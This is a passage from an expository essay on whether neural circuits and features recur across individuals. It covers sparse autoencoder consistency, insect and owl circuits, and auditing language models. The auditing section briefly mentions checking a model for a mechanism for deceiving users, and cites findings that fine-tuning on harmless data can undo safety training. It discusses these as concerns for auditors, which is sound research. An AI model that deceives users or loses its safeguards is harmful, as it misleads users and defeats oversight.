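where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents were shared, since the three-dimensional example would score 0.67 with none shared. The team had also chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result. Still, about 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model judged the descriptions of these pairs to be much more alike than those of pairs with low similarity. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51, and the most frequent 0.96.

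Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose that each activation is a sum of at most $k$ of $d$ features, and that no two such combinations give the same activations. Two dictionaries that both reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly, using at most $k$ items each time, must then be identical except for the order and scale of their items. The theorem guarantees this with a set of

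$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples. For 16 features used three at a time, that is 940,800. In the team's test on artificial data of this kind, TopK SAEs came close to the true features with only 50,000 examples, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary. But for 16,384 latents used 64 at a time the number exceeds $10^{360}$, while researchers train SAEs on billions of tokens. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the guarantee says little about them directly.

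In the team's other artificial tests, consistency also depended on the SAE's size relative to the number of true features. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the latents matched the true features well (0.95), but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs ended up with different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60, because the SAE couldn't represent every feature.

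Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 side with Paulo and Belrose, but show a cost in reconstruction:

| Type of SAE | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
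|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK, trained for several values of $k$ | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (each latent learns its own threshold) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that part of the conflict may arise because SAEs differ in how many of their latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Little in training moves a dead latent towards a counterpart in another run, so an SAE with many of them will look inconsistent even if its active latents agree well.

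### Agreement that comes from the starting point

Another way to make SAEs more consistent is to restrict their directions. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. On the vision model DINOv2, matched directions in different runs had an average similarity of 0.927 for archetypal SAEs, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. The two kinds reconstructed the activations about equally well.

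But Brzozowski and Chung noticed that all the archetypal runs had started with the same decoder directions. The method groups the activations into clusters and uses the cluster centers as the initial directions, so two runs have identical decoders before training starts. Because the similarity score compares decoders, it is already perfect at that point, even though the encoders and the order of the data differ between runs.

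They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions, with no restriction on where they could move. On a scale where 0 means identical decoders, two such runs ended 0.068 apart in the vision experiment, compared with 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. An experiment on Pythia-160M gave the same ranking. Archetypal SAE runs that started from different random directions became more alike, but more slowly than ordinary SAE runs did.

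These tests covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search for the best settings, so the restriction might help elsewhere. They are still strong evidence that the shared starting point produced much of the reported stability. If two SAEs start with the same directions and keep them, their agreement is weak evidence that the model's activations favor those directions.

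Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many independent runs, removed near duplicates, and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But as with the fly cell types of Schlegel and colleagues, these latents recur partly because the team selected them for doing so.

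### No basic set of latents

Even if SAEs trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, the question of how many latents an SAE should have would remain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be divided further. They tested completeness and indivisibility by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

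To test completeness, latents from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated something the smaller SAE already represented, but these could be swapped for the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE. Each increase in size, from 768 latents to 12,288, added some new information.

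Larger SAEs are more complete, but their latents aren't necessarily more basic. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each color and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single latent. Because training rewards using few latents at a time, it can favor "blue square" over the simpler "blue" and "square".

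Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split many latents into interpretable parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs.

This shows that researchers are unlikely to find a canonical set by making SAEs larger. It doesn't prove that no such set exists, and the team says it is uncertain whether one does. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is close to the pragmatic view of Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues reply that a practical description is more useful if its parts are stable. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher can choose a size for practical reasons and still check which latents recur at that size.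 The GPT-2 results suggest that a large share of the latents will recur.

### Latents in different language models

Comparing SAEs from two language models is harder, because both the model and the SAE differ. Decoder directions can't be compared directly, since separately trained models may represent the same features in rotated coordinates. A researcher can instead run the same text through both models and look for latents that fire in the same places. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Junxuan Wang and colleagues, *Towards Universality*, which identified corresponding SAE latents in language models with different architectures.

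The share of latents that match between two models is hard to interpret without knowing what share match between two SAEs trained on the same model. Suppose 50% match between the two models. If 55% match between two SAEs trained on one of them, most of the mismatch may come from the SAEs, but if 95% match, the models probably differ.

As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few latents were stable. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the model learned, not just on how SAEs work. But automatic descriptions of latents in the random model could still score well, so similar latent descriptions in two models are weak evidence that the models share a feature.

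Shared starting weights can also create false agreement. A 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the study's positive results probably depend on this.

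## Whether explaining a circuit requires a second individual like the first

In *The scope of neuroethology*, Hoyle (1984) printed a diagram of the circuit behind a startled locust's jump. The diagram combines findings about neurons from eight papers that several laboratories published between 1953 and 1981, so it draws on work on many locusts. Successes like this may suggest that researchers can explain a circuit only if a second individual has the same parts as the first. There are two arguments for this claim. The pooling argument is about how researchers put an explanation together, and the generality argument is about which individuals the explanation covers.

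### The pooling argument

1. Explaining a circuit means saying which cells belong to it, how they connect and what each contributes to the behaviour.

2. One animal cannot supply all of this, so researchers have to combine experiments on several.

3. Results from two animals fit together only if researchers know which cell in one corresponds to which cell in the other.

4. Only identified neurons give them that correspondence.

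If all four premises are true, nobody can explain a circuit that lacks identified neurons.

Graham Hoyle, who worked on locusts, came close to accepting this. He wrote that the only way to understand a behavioural act fully is through the individual neurons that produce it and the circuits in which they operate. He thought this was almost impossible for most vertebrate behaviour because the cells are far too numerous and too inaccessible.

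Bullock later wrote that some enthusiasts had defined neuroethology as the explanation of natural behaviour by circuits of known cells, citing Hoyle's article. This fairly describes the kind of explanation Hoyle wanted, but he defined the field by the behaviour it studied. He wanted neuroethologists to concentrate on fixed action patterns, which are instinctive sequences of movement that an animal performs in much the same way each time. He therefore left out the gill reflex of *Aplysia* and the stomach rhythm of lobsters, although researchers knew the cells of both unusually well.

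Colleagues who studied vertebrates replied that where an invertebrate uses one neuron, a vertebrate uses many roughly equivalent ones, so what is learned about one cell in a cluster should hold for the rest. Hoyle answered that nobody had shown this for any cluster during behaviour, which was a reasonable objection in 1984. In a commentary printed with the article, Ulrich Bässler suspected that general statements might be possible only for groups of neurons. He wrote that mammals and insects certainly don't walk with the same kinds and numbers of cells, but perhaps they use groups with similar functions.

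### One animal, or one type of cell

The premise that one animal cannot supply all the data needed to explain a circuit depends on the techniques available. It was already doubtful for the crab's stomach ganglion, which keeps its rhythm for hours in a dish, and later work on the mouse weakened it further. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), the MICrONS consortium reported recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse's visual cortex, then slicing the same tissue and reconstructing its wiring. Because the activity and the wiring came from the same mouse, the consortium did not have to match neurons between animals.

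But the wiring was mapped last, so a researcher who suspects from it that certain cells are necessary for a response has to silence those cells in another mouse, and needs some way to find them there. Gathering everything from one individual works best for describing a circuit, but testing an idea from that description usually takes a second animal.

However, finding the same cell type in the second animal is often enough, even without identified neurons. It was enough when researchers used light to activate 106 types in living flies. But cells of one type may not be fully interchangeable. Bullock guessed that sets of more than a few thousand fully redundant neurons are rare, and that partial overlap between cells is relatively common. If he was right, an experiment on a type can show what the group does and still miss differences within it.

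In 1978 Bullock also proposed a category between the single named cell and the type with many members. His term, "addressable neurons", covers identified neurons and also cells that lie close together in a group and share functions to some degree. The term did not catch on, but it describes the cells in one of the best-known vertebrate circuits quite well.

### The barn owl's delay lines

A barn owl can catch a mouse in total darkness by listening. Sound from the left reaches the owl's left ear a fraction of a millisecond before its right ear, and the size of this time difference indicates the sound's direction. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recount how the explanation of this ability began with behaviour. Experiments in the 1930s established that time differences between the ears matter for locating sounds. In 1948 the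 psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that slowly conducting nerves measure the difference and that a cell's position in an array represents the result.

His idea requires delay lines, which are nerve fibres that deliver their spikes later to cells further along them, and coincidence detectors, which are cells that fire most when spikes from both ears arrive together.

Imagine a row of such cells of length $D$. Fibres carrying signals from the left ear enter at one end, and fibres from the right ear enter at the other. Spikes travel at speed $v$ and enter the row at times $t_L$ and $t_R$. They reach a cell at distance $x$ from the left fibres' end simultaneously when

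$$t_L + \frac{x}{v} = t_R + \frac{D-x}{v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_R - t_L = \frac{2x - D}{v}$$

In a row 0.8 millimetres long, with signals travelling at 4 millimetres per millisecond (round numbers for illustration), the middle cell responds best when the sound reaches both ears at once. The position of the best-responding cell depends on the difference in arrival time between the ears. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, that cell is 0.6 millimetres from the end where the left fibres enter, because the left signal must travel further for the two signals to arrive together.

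Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found this arrangement in the owl's brainstem (*A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the brain stem of the barn owl*, 1990). In the nucleus laminaris, fibres from the same side of the head enter from the top and those from the opposite side from below. Carr and Konishi recorded from both sets of fibres inside the nucleus and found that their spikes' delay changed steadily with depth. The nucleus's own neurons responded to either ear alone, but most when spikes from the two sides arrived together.

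None of these cells had its own name. The researchers needed to know only which nucleus the cells were in, which ear a fibre served and how deep the electrode was. They could combine recordings from different places because depth has a consistent meaning in this nucleus. Neurons therefore don't have to be identified to provide a correspondence. Some correspondence is still necessary, since recordings from different owls would be hard to combine if each bird's fibres ran in a different direction.

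Hoyle knew Konishi's earlier work on owls and objected that it did not address how the nervous system controls movement. The 1990 result does not address this either. It explains how the owl measures a time difference, but not how the bird turns its head or strikes, so someone who accepts only complete accounts of a behaviour will find it unfinished. Still, measuring a time difference is a clear function with a known mechanism, and most accounts of circuits in any animal cover only part of a behaviour.

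### The generality argument

The owl result would be of little interest if it held for only one bird, and this is where the generality argument begins.

1. An explanation of a kind of system, such as the escape swim of *Tritonia*, has to be true of its members generally, and not just of the slug in the dish.

2. If the explanation cites something that some members lack, it is false of those members.

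3. It may therefore cite only what the members share.

4. What they share is their components, with the same connections and strengths.

On this argument, researchers can pool nothing and still need repeated wiring, because without it they would have only a collection of separate biographies.

The last premise is the weak one. Members of a kind can share a relation between quantities, such as the slower recovery of one cell type, which sets the firing order in crabs, or statistics, as flies do in the random wiring of the mushroom body. They can also share a method while differing in their parts. He and colleagues give the example of a cash register, which performs addition whether it represents numbers in decimal or binary and whether it is made of mechanical parts or silicon.

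The third premise also needs qualifying, because an explanation can include a property that differs between members if it also includes that property's effect. After a cut to the commissure, *Tritonia* with stronger inhibition from C2 to VSI lose more of their swim. This rule appears to cover both strong and weak synapses. So the generality argument is sound if "what the members share" includes rules, relations and statistics, but not if it means only identical parts.

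### Whether varying properties can be left out

Biologists rarely know in advance which properties an explanation has to include. Even a simple circuit has far more properties than a model can include, and anyone who simplifies will probably leave out something important. To help researchers choose, Bullock suggested that properties which vary between specimens are probably less important. He offered this only as an approximation and added that few researchers had used it explicitly.

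A little algebra shows when the rule works. Let $y$ be some feature of the behaviour, such as the period of a rhythm, and let it depend on two properties, $x$ and $z$. For small changes, $\Delta y = a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta z$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how much each property matters. Across animals,

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = a^2\operatorname{Var}(x) + b^2\operatorname{Var}(z) + 2ab\operatorname{Cov}(x,z)$$

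If $x$ and $z$ vary independently, the last term is zero and the others can't be negative, so the size of $a$ can't exceed the standard deviation of $y$ divided by that of $x$. If a conductance varies by 50% between animals and the period by only 5%, changing the conductance by 10% should change the period by at most 1%. Bullock's rule holds in this case, and a modeller can ignore the conductance or give it any typical value.

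The rule can fail when one property compensates for another. Let $a$ and $b$ both be 1, and let the two properties each have a variance of 4 and a covariance of −4. The variance of $y$ is then $4 + 4 - 8 = 0$, so every animal behaves identically even though $x$ varies widely. Raising $x$ alone by 2 in any one animal would still change its behaviour by 2, but across animals this effect is hidden because $z$ varies in the opposite direction. Correlations among conductances and synaptic strengths in crabs suggest that this can happen, and such compensation can also make averages misleading. Bullock himself noted in the same essay that simple nervous systems seem able to achieve one behaviour in several ways. Hoyle, for example, became convinced that locusts can use their identified neurons differently in what looks like the same walk, although others disputed this.

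The rule also fails when the behaviour differs between individuals, because the varying property may be the cause. Flies with more asymmetric wiring in their dorsal cluster neurons hold a straighter course towards an object, so a model without the asymmetry would omit what makes flies differ in this behaviour. The value of $a$ can also change with conditions. In *Tritonia*, for example, the cut changed the importance of the synapse from C2 to VSI.

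Changing a property within one animal is therefore a better test of its importance than comparing many animals. Comparisons still help researchers decide what to test, but relying on them alone could lead researchers to dismiss an important property because another property compensates for its variation.

A similar assumption is common in research on trained networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that anyone who studies an effect across random seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. Sometimes this works, as with latents that rarely recur between sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which mostly had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. But a network that uses frequency 14 to add numbers fails without it, even though most other runs never use that frequency. The variation between runs shows only that a general account of the method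 can leave out frequency 14.

Individual differences in behaviour are a problem here too. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which training runs fell into clusters that generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms. In one, researchers trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging over the seeds would have removed the effect the researchers wanted to explain.

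### Auditing one model

Exact copies of a trained network meet the need behind the pooling argument. Any number of researchers can work on the same units, which is the advantage Olah saw in sharing one network. A test that ruins one copy leaves the others intact, so researchers can map the wiring and intervene on it without having to do both in one individual, as they must with a mouse.

The generality argument may not apply either. If an auditor wants to know whether a released language model contains a mechanism for deceiving users, the auditor doesn't need to know what another training run would have produced, because every user has the same weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls research meant to characterise a single case "idiographic" and research meant to find general laws "nomothetic". Trott accepts that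 generalisation between models is not a concern for purely idiographic research.

This is a strong case for studying one model thoroughly, but even an auditor concerned with only one model has to generalise to inputs that nobody has tried. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers can be misled when they check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it. They cite work on the language model BERT in which single units seemed to represent simple concepts, partly because the data sets covered a narrow range of text. Repeating the analysis can also matter, because two SAEs trained on the same model may produce different lists of features.

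The usual reply is that the audit goes out of date when the company trains a new model from scratch, because the old unit numbers don't correspond to the new model's units. How much of the work the auditor must redo depends on what recurs in the new model. If only weak universality holds, so that models share principles but not particular circuits, the auditor at least knows which methods to test for. If even the principles don't recur, the old audit provides little more than practice with the tools.

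Automation could weaken this reply, because if software could quickly find the circuits in each new model, starting over would take little work. Trott answers that a theory of which models resemble each other would still give researchers terms for describing the results, and would itself be a sign of progress. Those are good reasons for a scientist to want the theory, but they are less persuasive for an auditor, who could manage without it if the automated tools were reliable.

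Biderman and colleagues look for generality in the training process instead. They accept that explaining why a finished model gave a certain answer is useful to companies for product assurance and compliance, but they consider it scientifically limited. They argue that researchers should explain how training produces a mechanism, because such an account can apply to any model the process produces. For instance, researchers noticed that internal syntactic structure forms suddenly in some language models. They changed when it formed and confirmed that it triggers a later improvement in grammar. The models share this cause, and may do so even if they store the structure in different units.

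The paper also considers the objection that companies are deploying models now and can't wait for a theory. It calls the concern legitimate but says a science of training would supplement the short-term safeguards. The two kinds of work answer different questions, so an audit of today's model doesn't have to wait for the theory.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, for example to follow instructions. The new model starts with the original's weights, so its unit 347 began as unit 347 of the original. Researchers therefore have no reordering to undo when they compare the two, and the comparison is closer to one worm at two ages than to two worms.

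Prakash, Shaham and colleagues tested how well a circuit survives fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They studied how the language model LLaMA-7B keeps track of objects, as when a text states which item is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one. Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic did this better than the original but used largely the same circuit. They improved mainly because they better handled the information about an object's position that the circuit already used.

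Features seem to carry over fairly well too. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base models to versions fine-tuned for conversation. The SAEs reconstructed the new activations well for a Mistral model and a Qwen model, but poorly for an early Gemma model. So common ancestry is good evidence of shared features but doesn't guarantee them. Reconstruction is also an average measure, so an SAE could do well while missing a few features that fine-tuning had added, and those might be the ones an auditor cares about.

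The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Biderman and colleagues cite work suggesting that biases from the original training persist through fine-tuning, which fits the idea that much of the parent's internal structure survives. But they also cite findings that further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. A descendant can therefore keep most of its parent's features and still lose the behaviour that the audit was meant to confirm. It makes sense to use the parent's audit as a list of things to recheck in the descendant, rather than as proof that the descendant would pass.

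### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

For models without a common parent, researchers have to decide what would count as the same circuit. Neurophysiologists compare cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott borrows from this approach to propose five kinds of correspondence between models. The last column below lists what each kind could help a researcher predict about a new model.

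| Correspondence | What recurs | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | That a search is worthwhile |
| Developmental | It forms at a similar point in training | When it will appear |
| Positional | It lies in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | Where to look |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in similar ways | Which partners to look for |
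| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations | Which weights or directions to examine |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum, and probably the only kind that is strictly necessary. Other kinds add confidence and detail. Induction heads meet this minimum, and they also recur in timing, relative position and their pairing with previous-token heads. Trott suggests looking for other mechanisms that operate directly on sequences of tokens and clearly help predict the next one.

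To try out the scheme, Trott measured attention to the previous token in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The score for head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. Trott recorded the highest-scoring head in every run at 16 points in training.

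Timing was very consistent. Strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens, in all four model sizes, and a single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the top scores. Larger models developed it slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. Position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and position varied even more between model sizes. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar result from Rivière and Trott, in which the heads most responsible for settling a word's meaning were in different layers in different seeds.

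The agreement in timing is real, but high correlations (they averaged 0.99 between runs of one size and 0.95 between sizes) are to be expected because every curve starts low, rises and levels off. The early measurements are about a factor of two apart, which would hide smaller differences in timing. The highest-scoring head may also change from one measurement to the next, so the curve describes the model as a whole and not the history of one component. Trott acknowledges that attention to the previous token doesn't show what a head contributes to the model's predictions, so the study has not yet established functional correspondence.

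These results justify a fairly confident forecast of when previous-token heads will form in another seed of Pythia, and a much weaker forecast of where. They give little basis for predictions about a model with a different architecture or different data. Trott describes the test as a lower bound, reasoning that if generalisation is realistic at all, it should succeed for a simple head in nearly identical models. Harder tests need more models that differ in controlled ways, and few exist because developers mostly train and release models for their own research or commercial reasons.
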